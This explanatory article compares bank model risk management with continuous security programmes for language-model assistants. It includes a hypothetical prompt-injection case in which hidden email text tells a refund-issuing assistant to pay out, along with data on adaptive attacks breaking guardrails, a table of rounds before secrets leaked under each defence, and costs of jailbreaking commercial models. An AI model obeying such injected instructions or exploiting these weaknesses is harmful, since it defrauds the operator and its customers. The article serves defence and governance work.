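# Continuous risk management and security programmes for deployed AI, compared with traditional model risk management

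## What model risk management checks and what language models change

Banks and other firms use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what an asset is worth and which payments look fraudulent. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Firms control this risk through model risk management, which consists of model inventory, validation, monitoring and governance. In validation, the best-known part, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and fit for its stated use.

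Many of the same firms now deploy language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. A stranger can attack a language model by writing to it, the supplier can replace it from one week to the next, and the firm may have connected it to software that pays out money. A firm that deploys one therefore also needs a security programme, the standing staff, procedures and controls that protect deployed AI systems against attack and misuse. This work overlaps a good deal with model risk management, and the differences are easiest to see by starting with model risk management, the older of the two.

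### Models and model risk under SR 11-7

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* was the reference text in the United States for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. Practitioners call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it.

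The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scorecard, for example, assigns points for an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the total represents the likelihood of repayment. Some of a model's inputs may be expert judgement, as long as its output is quantitative.

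The agencies attribute model risk to two main causes. The model may be wrong because of bad data, a coding error or a poor assumption. Or people may use a sound model for something its developers never intended, as when a lender uses a scorecard fitted to salaried borrowers to assess self-employed ones. The second cause is why validation always refers to a stated use. It is also a good reason to approve AI systems by use case, meaning one system used for one purpose, with its own data, permissions and users.

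Validation under SR 11-7 had three elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators read the documentation, question the choice of data and variables, and test the model. They change inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by a sensible amount, and they try extreme values to find where the model breaks down.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** This begins on the day the model goes into business use. Staff verify that data feeds are still accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that a log records every change. They compare the model with alternatives, and they count overrides, the cases in which a user ignores or reverses the output. A high override rate often means that the model needs rebuilding.
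- **Outcomes analysis.** Staff compare what the model estimated with what then happened. Back-testing is the strict form: the comparison covers a period that the developers did not use when they built the model.

All three rested on a principle that the agencies called "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by objective, informed people with an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get the model changed. If these reviewers found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

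The agencies also told banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on use, the date of the last update, the people responsible, the validation dates, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Firms commonly add a risk tier, which groups use cases subject to equally strict controls, so that a model used for a large loan book gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts queues in branches.

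### A fraud detector on later data

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) includes an experiment that shows what these checks can catch. Uddin trained several fraud detectors on 590,540 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and scored the detectors by AUC.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of honest transactions wrongly flagged, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. There is an easier way to read the number. Pick one fraudulent and one honest transaction at random; the AUC is the probability that the model gives the fraudulent one the higher score:

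AUC = P(score of a random fraud > score of a random honest transaction)

A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every case correctly scores 1. The measure suits models that rank risks, but it doesn't measure how many frauds the bank will stop, because that depends on where the bank sets the threshold.

One of the detectors was an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in sequence. It reached an AUC of 0.9205 on a random sample of transactions held back from training. Testing on a random sample overstates a model's performance because the training data include transactions from the same weeks as the test data. So Uddin retrained the network on the earliest 75% of transactions and tested it on the latest 25% (147,635 transactions), where its AUC was 0.8579. This means that, when comparing one positive and one negative transaction, the network ranked about 8 in every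 100 pairs the wrong way round in the first test and about 14 in the second.

This is drift, a loss of performance that occurs when live data move away from the data the developers used. The score for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, fell only from 0.9021 to 0.9004 on the same two tests. A validator who looked only at the random sample would have picked the LSTM over XGBoost and had the weaker detector for the months that followed. A blend of the two performed best on the random sample but worse than XGBoost alone on the later data.

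Uddin turns the result into rules for monitoring. The bank computes AUC each month over the latest 30 days and retrains the LSTM if the figure stays below 0.85 for two consecutive months. It also tracks which inputs most affect the model's scores, because a change there can show up weeks before accuracy falls. The 0.85 floor is somewhat questionable because the LSTM's 0.8579 is above it, so the network could fall that far without setting off the alarm. Uddin based the floor on this result and advises banks to recalibrate it on their own data. An additional alarm tied to the size of the fall would be sensible. The evidence comes from one dataset, although the two methods ranked the same when Uddin split it at other dates.

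### Was it ever a one-time check?

Critics often describe model risk management as a single inspection before launch. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) says that current frameworks assume static algorithms and "one-time validations". *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) calls validation "a point-in-time exercise" and proposes a replacement for the traditional inventory.

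SR 11-7's covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for banks to keep validating models after they go into use and to review each one at least once a year, or more often if warranted. The guidance itself also called for validation of material changes. Ordinary model risk management includes ongoing monitoring, such as tracking a fraud detector's AUC every month.

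The critics are more convincing about practice. Kurshan and colleagues report that traditional financial institutions often still depend on manual, periodic reviews, which fall far short of what a system in constant use requires. The guidance itself also has a gap that more frequent reviews would not close. The agencies said monitoring should detect changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and market conditions, but they did not list deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The rule that only approved people may alter the code is about as close as the guidance came to addressing security, and it does not stop an attacker who works through a language model's ordinary inputs without changing the code.

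### The rules since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and much looser. It counts only "complex" quantitative methods as models, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for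 Banks* (2026). The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The guidance also does not contain enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The guidance keeps the three elements of validation but drops the annual review, and the timing and frequency of reviews now depend on the model. Independence also matters less, because the agencies now judge validation by the rigour of the review rather than by reporting lines.

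A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud detector but not its chatbot. These systems still need controls, which the footnote leaves each bank to choose through its own risk management and governance. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of AI, though examiners have had a framework for these systems since November in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). That title uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because President Trump signed an order replacing the term on 29 September 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. Some federal agencies still use "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence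 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The exclusion changed less than it may seem. SR 11-7's definition of a model covered only methods with a quantitative output, so a system that writes letters to customers was already at the edge of that definition or outside it. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to apply a rigorous control process to qualitative methods outside the definition.

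### Language models, agents and an example

A language model builds its reply one fragment at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, then software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model receives the firm's standing instructions, the customer's question and any document fetched from a database as one continuous text. Suppliers mark each part and train their models to give priority to the firm's instructions. This helps, but the priority is a learned tendency that a cleverly worded passage can overcome.

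Prompt injection is an attack that exploits that weakness by placing instructions in text the model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's wishes. The damage depends on what else the model can access. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. The model writes a request, such as "look up this account", in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from that result.

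A hypothetical bank uses an assistant of this kind to handle 50,000 customer conversations a day. The assistant reads account records and incoming emails, and can issue refunds of up to $200. A fraudster with an account at the bank emails a routine complaint about a fee. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the fraudster claims that a supervisor has approved a $200 refund and tells the assistant to pay it at once. When the assistant opens the email, this hidden text enters the model's input alongside the bank's own instructions. If the model follows it, the fraudster gets the refund without using a password or breaking into any system. The refund software receives a well-formed request from an authorised system, and the payment log looks normal.

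Banks defend against such attacks with guardrails, which are rules, filters or classifiers that block forbidden inputs or outputs. Guardrails vary widely in strength. A rule in the refund software can reject any payment above $200, whatever the model writes, but a classifier that scans emails for hidden instructions will miss some of them. There are also mathematically proven limits to what guardrails can guarantee.

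To find out how many attacks get through, a firm uses a red team, meaning people or software that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. If the bank's red team sends the assistant 200 doctored emails and six produce a refund, the attack success rate is 3% for those emails and that version of the assistant. Another team with better emails may get a very different figure.

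### The assistant beside a credit scorecard

A bank can list the scorecard and the assistant in the same inventory, but they differ in five ways that matter to the people who approve them.

A scorecard takes a fixed list of input fields, and a validator can test each field across its whole range. The bank's assistant accepts any text, from customers and from anyone else who can email the bank. The traditional sensitivity test, in which a validator changes an input slightly and checks the output, has no clear meaning for the assistant because changing one letter can reverse an instruction, as when "do not refund" becomes "do now refund".

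**Repeatability.** A scorecard always returns the same score for the same applicant, but the assistant may answer the same question in different ways, because software draws each fragment at random from the model's probabilities. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent can also call different tools, in a different order, on identical prompts. Passing a test therefore shows only that the paths the agent took during that test were acceptable. For the riskiest agents, they would require at least 500 sampled reasoning traces before release; the example assistant handles 500 conversations in about 15 minutes.

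**Control over changes.** The bank decides when its scorecard changes, but the language model inside the assistant usually belongs to a supplier, who may alter it on their own schedule. A system validated yesterday can therefore run on a different model today without anyone at the bank having changed anything. Bought-in models are an old problem, and SR 11-7 sensibly advised banks to obtain the vendor's test results, monitor the product on their own outcomes, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. Changes now come faster, however, and can enter in more places. An employee who rewrites two lines of the assistant's instructions may alter its purpose, and that edit may never pass through the bank's change control.

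Traditional models also face adversaries. Loan applicants overstate their income, and Uddin attributes the LSTM's decline to patterns that shift as fraudsters change tactics. But an applicant who lies corrupts one input to one decision, and the scorecard still adds up points as before, whereas a hostile email can change the task that the assistant is carrying out. Attackers also try many versions of an email, keep the one that works and send it again, so the bank can learn little about attacks from an average error rate measured on honest customers.

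**Power to act.** A scorecard produces a number for a lending officer or another program to act on, whereas the assistant pays refunds itself. If every conversation in a day ended in the maximum refund, the bank would lose $10 million. Nobody expects that, but the bank's permissions set this maximum loss, so a more accurate model would not reduce it. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that traditional model risk management has no terms to distinguish a system that can only read from one that can write.

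Of the five, the adversary and the power to act are together the main reason a security programme is needed. If staff used the same language model only to summarise the bank's own published brochures, with no tools connected, it would still be unpredictable and still belong to a supplier, but the bank could govern it much as it governs any other bought-in model.

### From supplier choice to retirement

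Security work continues throughout a system's life. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of that life, dividing it into 32 stages: six for data, nine for making the model, five for distributing it and twelve for running it in an application. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed or how an attacker could reach it. Updates, for example, have a separate stage from first delivery because they often install automatically, without review. The paper derives the stages from an analysis of earlier frameworks and research. It does not measure whether firms that follow all 32 suffer fewer successful attacks, and it suggests that firms adopt the scheme gradually.

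A bank that buys its model enters this sequence late. It takes over responsibility from the supplier for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with an AI, but it typically sees little of how the supplier chose the data or trained the model. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act and two widely used standards by stage. Ten of the 11 provisions that apply to data and model-making shape decisions, while all 22 that apply later require evidence, such as logs and incident reports. They acknowledge that the sorting involves judgement, but the pattern suggests that a bank can complete all its paperwork and still know very little about the choices that made its model easy or hard to attack.

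For such a buyer the 32 stages come down to about seven, and most of them need both kinds of work.

| Stage | Validation work | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data and supplier | Judge whether the supplier's test results fit the bank's use | Verify where the model comes from; agree how the supplier announces changes |
| Design | Document the purpose, the instructions and the known limits | Restrict data access and tools; place guardrails |
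| Testing before release | Measure accuracy and consistency on realistic customer questions | Have a red team attack the system; record the attack success rate |
| Approval | Confirm fitness for the stated use; enter the system in the inventory | Confirm that the remaining weaknesses are tolerable at this risk tier |
| Live operation | Track drift, complaints and overrides | Watch for attacks; update filters and rules |
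| Change or incident | Repeat the tests that the change could affect | Contain the damage; repeat old attacks and try new ones |
| Retirement | Close the inventory entry and keep the records | Revoke keys and permissions; delete stored data |

The "change or incident" row ends in reapproval, a new decision that the system may stay in use. SR 11-7 similarly required validation of material changes. Reapproval comes up far more often for the example assistant, because a new model version from the supplier, an edit to the instructions, an additional tool or a successful attack can each require it.

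Retirement gets the least attention. Only a few of the frameworks that Batzolis and colleagues reviewed cover it explicitly, although old access keys can stay valid after a system is retired and discarded models may contain data that an attacker can extract. If the bank switches the assistant off but forgets to revoke the key that let it issue refunds, anyone who finds that key can try to use it.

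## Why a single approval cannot settle security

Periodic reviews can keep up with ordinary drift because customers whose habits change are not trying to defeat the model. If the bank refits its forecast of branch queues, customers will not change their habits again in response.

An approval records how the bank's assistant fared against attacks that somebody had already thought of, but attackers respond to defences. After release, they can study the assistant's defence before they write anything. When the assistant ignores a doctored email, its reply may even help the fraudster reword the email by showing which part gave it away.

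### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that were not designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse), adapting their attacks to each defence's design. None was robust. Human red teamers succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

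*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The defences that did best against fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50% once the attacker could watch what the agent did and revise the injected text.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) followed this process round by round in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a language model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. In each round the attacking model sent ten messages, and the five that came closest fed into the next round. After 25 rounds, or 250 messages, none of the defences in this table had suffered a critical leak, which normally meant the loss of all three secrets. By round 277, all but one had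 suffered such a leak.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and a classifier on incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the model's instructions | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| A ranking that puts the operator's instructions first | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions | 277 |
| A fixed check on outgoing replies | None in 500 rounds |

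Scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped in a single round, when the critical leaks appeared. A tester who extrapolated from the early rounds would have badly underestimated the risk.

The fixed check later withstood 15,000 attacks without a leak, but that result is weaker than it looks. The check blocks any reply that repeats part of the model's instructions word for word, and the scoring also looks for word-for-word matches, so a reply with the token spelled backwards could have passed the check and still scored zero. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The paper is also a little too critical of defences that rely on the model. With all of those defences combined and the fixed check removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none extracted a secret.

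A failed attack does not always show that a system is secure. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, describes testing the trained agent with software that optimises its attacks against the target. The software never received a signal that distinguished better attacks from worse ones, so it could not improve. The paper rightly does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. A bank whose supplier reports a 0% success rate for an adaptive attack should ask whether the attacker ever got useful feedback.

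### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that even better defences than these could not end the contest between attackers and defenders. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the May-June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt.

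The proof adapts a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be listed by a machine, then some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the lengths of computer programs.

Vassilev considers an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length, and a policy that forbids some prompts. Vassilev treats guardrails as "checkers", which are programs that receive a statement and a proposed proof, and accept only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it.

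There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because any forbidden prompt can be made into a longer one. Someone can put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, followed by an instruction to ignore the question. The system still processes the forbidden part, so the new prompt is also forbidden, and it can be lengthened again in the same way.

The main argument then concerns the statement T that "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt, n is a whole number, and length is measured in bits. A very short program can output a prompt that repeats the same word a million times, since it only has to contain the word and the count. Any program that outputs a long prompt with no pattern must be at least nearly as long as the prompt itself.

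1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T must be true for infinitely many of them.
2. Now write a search program. It goes through the forbidden prompts of up to i bits and the possible proofs of up to i bits, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each pair it runs the checker to see whether the proof establishes T for that prompt. At the first acceptance it prints the prompt and stops.
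3. The search program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. Writing down one billion, for example, takes 30 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. Suppose the search program stops and prints x. The checker has then accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. But the search program has just output x, and it is shorter than n bits. This is a contradiction, so the search program never stops.
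5. The search would eventually reach any valid proof. Since it never stops, the checker accepts no proof of T for any forbidden prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many of them.

The trick resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase has fewer than sixty letters, yet it seems to define that number.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

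### Where the argument falls short

The conclusion does not follow, because the statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt. A guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden.

The theorem cannot show that perfect filters are impossible, because it also holds for a policy that has one. Suppose the bank forbids every prompt that contains the word "refund". There are infinitely many such prompts, and one line of code catches them all. Steps 1 to 5 still show that, for a large n, no checker can prove T for any of these prompts.

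The search in step 2 has another problem. To go through the forbidden prompts of up to i bits, the program must be able to identify them, and a program that can do that for every i is already an exact filter. The proof could use the weaker assumption that a program can list forbidden prompts one after another, without ever establishing that a prompt is allowed. Even that is a substantial assumption in an argument about how hard forbidden prompts are to recognise.

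Vassilev defines the set of forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so a prompt that gets through does not count as forbidden, even if the bank wanted to stop it. The paper needs one set for the prompts the bank wants to stop and another for those its guardrails catch.

Real systems can only accept a limited amount of text at once (the context window), so Vassilev also gives a finite version of the theorem. In one of the proof's two cases, each forbidden prompt is the output of some program of n bits or fewer, so T is false for every forbidden prompt. The checker accepts no proof of T, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem. But this result is trivial because no sound checker accepts a proof of a false statement, and the theorem was supposed to provide a true statement that the checker could not verify.

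In the other case, T is true for at least one forbidden prompt, and the search argument runs as before. But a program only slightly longer than the prompt can print any prompt that fits in the window, so T can be true only while n is below roughly the size of the window. The search program must be shorter than n, and it contains the checker. A window of a million tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text, averaging about four characters) holds some 32 million bits. If the checker is a classifier with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, it takes up 16 billion bits. Unless someone could compress it about 500-fold, the search program would be too long for any usable n, and the contradiction would never arise.

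Vassilev's stronger argument is that nobody can test every prompt. The 26 letters and a space alone can form 27 to the power of 1,000 different strings of 1,000 characters, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The paper also lists ways to hide a harmful request in ambiguous language, such as spreading it across a conversation or wrapping it in a fictional scenario. These are good reasons to expect gaps in a guardrail, but they don't prove that every guardrail has one.

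### When an exact guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), published in November, gives a more precise result. It defines a policy as the set of outputs that a system must not release. A guard is a program that looks at a prompt and the model's output and either blocks the output or lets it pass. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It is easy to meet either condition alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing.

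Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite string. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines, for any string, whether it complies with the policy.

If there is such an algorithm, the bank can use it as the guard. Conversely, suppose the bank already has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden. It tries every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces that string. This search always ends because the model can produce any string. The bank then gives the guard the prompt and the string, and the guard's output shows whether the string is forbidden. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

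By the theorem's second part, if the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many strings, a finite list of corrections would make it exact, which the first part rules out. No finite series of patches can therefore complete a guard for such a policy. This is close to the claim Vassilev wanted, and here the proof supports it.

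Some policies are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can judge every case correctly. One example is a rule against programs that ever make a certain payment. A program might run a second program to its end and then make the payment. It breaks the rule only if the second program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. A rule that allows only true statements of arithmetic is also undecidable. But a ban on a list of phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it exactly.

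Amer and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a model with a limit on the length of its replies. Such a model can produce only finitely many replies, so an exact guard exists in principle as a table with the correct verdict for each one. The bank's assistant has such a limit, so this exception applies to it. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can build the table for every length limit. An exact filter may also exist when no efficient one does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts can be computationally intractable.

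The theorem also implies nothing about average error, because a guard can be wrong on infinitely many strings that no customer will ever send or receive. For any pattern of ordinary use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the bank likes, but no general method produces such guards for an undecidable policy.

Average error matters less once somebody is choosing the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from a single use:

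expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. Suppose one in 1,000 of the example assistant's conversations is hostile, 3% of those attacks succeed and each success costs at least $200. The expected loss is then at least $0.006 per conversation, or $300 over a day's 50,000 conversations. If attackers later find an email that works every time, that minimum rises to $10,000 a day, even if the assistant's error rate with honest customers stays the same.

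### A refund cap and a promise not to mislead

Amer and colleagues also consider monitors, which check a program's actions as it runs and can stop any action before it happens. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. Monitoring a program is often easy even when predicting its behaviour is hard. For example, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a program will make a forbidden payment, but a monitor only has to compare each payment request with the rule.

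A monitor can guarantee a rule such as "never refund more than $200", because clever wording in an email cannot affect a comparison between two numbers. The guarantee holds only if the monitor checks every payment and can stop each one, so it would fail if the assistant could credit an account by a route the monitor does not cover.

A monitor that caps each refund at $200 enforces only that rule. A fraudster who hides a request for exactly $200 in an email stays within the cap, and so does one who obtains ten such refunds. The bank can add a daily limit per customer, which the monitor can also check by keeping a running total. But no such check will enforce "refund only customers who deserve it", because that requires a judgement about facts and intentions.

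The rule "never mislead a customer" is even harder to enforce, because whether a reply misleads depends on what is true, what the customer already believes and what they will conclude. A reply can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a customer thinking that an overdraft is free. Until someone specifies which replies count as misleading, a guard has no definite set of outputs to block.

Amer and colleagues' closest result concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that it is not a theorem about persuasion, so it would be wrong to say that mathematicians have proved this rule unenforceable. They advise writing rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated rate of error, for a stated use and a stated adversary, and naming the people who review the failures. For instance, the bank might tolerate a wrong answer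 about fees in one in 2,000 conversations with ordinary customers, and set a separate limit for customers who try to trick the assistant.

The bank can also use software to enforce parts of the promise. For example, it could require every fee in a reply to match the published price list, which a short program can check if the replies follow a fixed format. But guards that block too much cause other problems. An assistant that refuses to discuss fees will never misquote one, but a customer may miss a warning about a charge.

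One approval can therefore settle the $200 cap for as long as the refund software and the routes to it stay the same. The other rules need continuing work because the bank can only estimate how often they fail, and attackers can change that rate.

### NIST's cycle of testing and updating

In a summary of Vassilev's theorem published on 9 June 2026, NIST concluded that organisations should move from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating. It recommended that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, to find them before attackers do, and that developers update the guardrails against each one. Organisations should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

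At the example bank, a red team might find that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in the footer of a forwarded email. Engineers would then change how the system handles footers and replay the email, along with some variants, to test the change. Meanwhile, the payments team would look for past refunds that followed similar emails. The bank needs monitoring for this work because it cannot recover from an attack it has not noticed.

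The case for this cycle holds without the theorem, because the experiments on adaptive attacks support it much more directly. They show defences failing against opponents with realistic methods and modest budgets. Vassilev is modest about what updating achieves, saying that a prompt that worked against the old guardrails may fail against the new ones, and that covering known attacks "may be effective". This is plausible, but neither the article nor NIST's summary measures how much more effort or money an attacker needs after a given number of updates. An update can also break something that worked before, or give attackers a new pattern to exploit.

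In the summary, Vassilev describes NIST's goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", so that attacks become financially prohibitive. But an attack can become unprofitable before it exceeds the attacker's resources. A fraudster gives up when an attack costs more than it yields, while a hostile government may continue at a loss until its budget runs out. For a system that pays refunds of up to $200, the fraudster's threshold is usually the relevant one.

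### What an attack costs

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Let E be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them back where they started. So

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p

and the expected cost of a first success is c/p. The table uses a cost of $0.05 per attempt. Its last column contains the number of $200 refunds that would cover the attacker's costs.

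| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts | Expected cost | Refunds to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 33 | $1.67 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $50 | 1 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 | $200 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 250 |

At five cents per attempt, an attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts spends an average of $50 to obtain a $200 refund, even though that success rate may look excellent in a test report. The bank would have to push the rate below one in 4,000 before the attack cost more, on average, than the refund.

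The prize can also be larger than a single refund, because an email that works once will probably work again, and the attacker can keep sending it until the bank notices. If it works N times at $200 each, the attack is profitable when N × $200 is greater than c/p. If p is one in a million, the attacker breaks even after 250 refunds, which is only half a percent of the assistant's daily conversations. If the bank stops the attack after 20 refunds, the prize is $4,000, and a success rate below one in 80,000 makes the attack unprofitable. Halving the number of refunds that get through before detection helps as much as halving p. This is the best argument for including monitoring and quick recovery in the cycle, and it holds even if the guardrails never improve.

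*TRACE* (2026), which evaluates attacks that unfold over a whole conversation, uses the same kind of formula on test data. It divides the average effort per attack by the attack success rate, then compares the results with and without a defence. If a filter cuts the success rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 and the effort per attack stays the same, the result with the filter is 10 times the result without it. A bank could compare proposed guardrails this way, provided the attackers in the test adapt to each one.

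The formula c/p rests on several assumptions, most of which flatter the defender.

It assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But attackers learn, and in the experiment by Deep and colleagues the chance of a critical leak stayed close to zero for many rounds before rising sharply. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids the assumption by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death or relapse. Here the event is the first successful attack, and the analysis estimates the chance of success within a given budget. The resulting curve is more useful to a bank than a single rate because it shows whether persistent attackers do better.

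The formula also gives an average, and some attackers will succeed sooner. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, about one attacker in ten succeeds within 105 attempts, for a little over $5. If 100 fraudsters each give up after 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed and can sell the email to the others.

The cost per attempt, c, is also uncertain. Five cents might cover the computing needed to write and send a message, but a fraudster may also need bank accounts, and the cost rises if the bank closes them. A million attempts would equal 20 full days of the assistant's traffic, which ought to attract attention. An attacker who can practise on a similar system elsewhere avoids both problems. Cheaper computing would lower c, and if c falls tenfold, p must also fall tenfold to keep the expected cost the same.

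The cost of jailbreaking commercial models can vary widely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a lower bound for those models. The requests have little to do with bank refunds, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target, which could well be more powerful.

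The same tests show that p depends on the attacker as well as the system. Timm and colleagues found that 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 combinations chosen by experts. The success rate rose from about 6% to 77% with no change to the model, so a cost estimate based on an unskilled red team can be too high by a factor of ten or more.

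## Deciding what to cover, how strictly, and who is responsible

A red team can attack only the systems it knows about, so a security programme starts with a list of the bank's AI systems, including those that nobody thinks of as AI projects. The bank can then decide how strictly to control each system and who is responsible for it.

### Listing every use case

Each inventory entry should describe a use case, not a model. The example bank may license one language model and use it to draft letters for staff, answer customers and pay refunds. A list of models would have one line for all three uses, although only the refund use lets an attacker take money directly by sending an email. One use case may also depend on several models, such as a language model and the classifier that screens its emails.

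The bank can easily list the systems it built itself because they have budgets and managers, but AI features inside purchased software are harder to find. A supplier of call-centre software may add automatic summaries in a routine update, and staff may rely on them for months before anyone in risk management finds out. In a 2026 survey by Ncontracts, which sells vendor-management software to financial institutions, only 9% of organisations had identified and documented which of their vendors use AI. Ncontracts benefits commercially from a low figure, but even if the true figure were five times as high, most institutions would still lack a list.

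Finding all the AI in use takes more than one kind of search. Contracts and release notes list the features that suppliers chose to announce. Network logs show which staff and programs send data to outside model suppliers, and cloud bills and expense claims show who is paying. But traffic to a feature that runs on the software supplier's own servers looks ordinary, so somebody has to ask the supplier. It also helps to ask staff what they use, and to promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

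An inventory with a full entry for every spell checker would soon be out of date. A one-line entry is enough for a feature that reads no customer data, takes in no text from outside the bank and cannot change anything in another system. Everything else needs a full entry.

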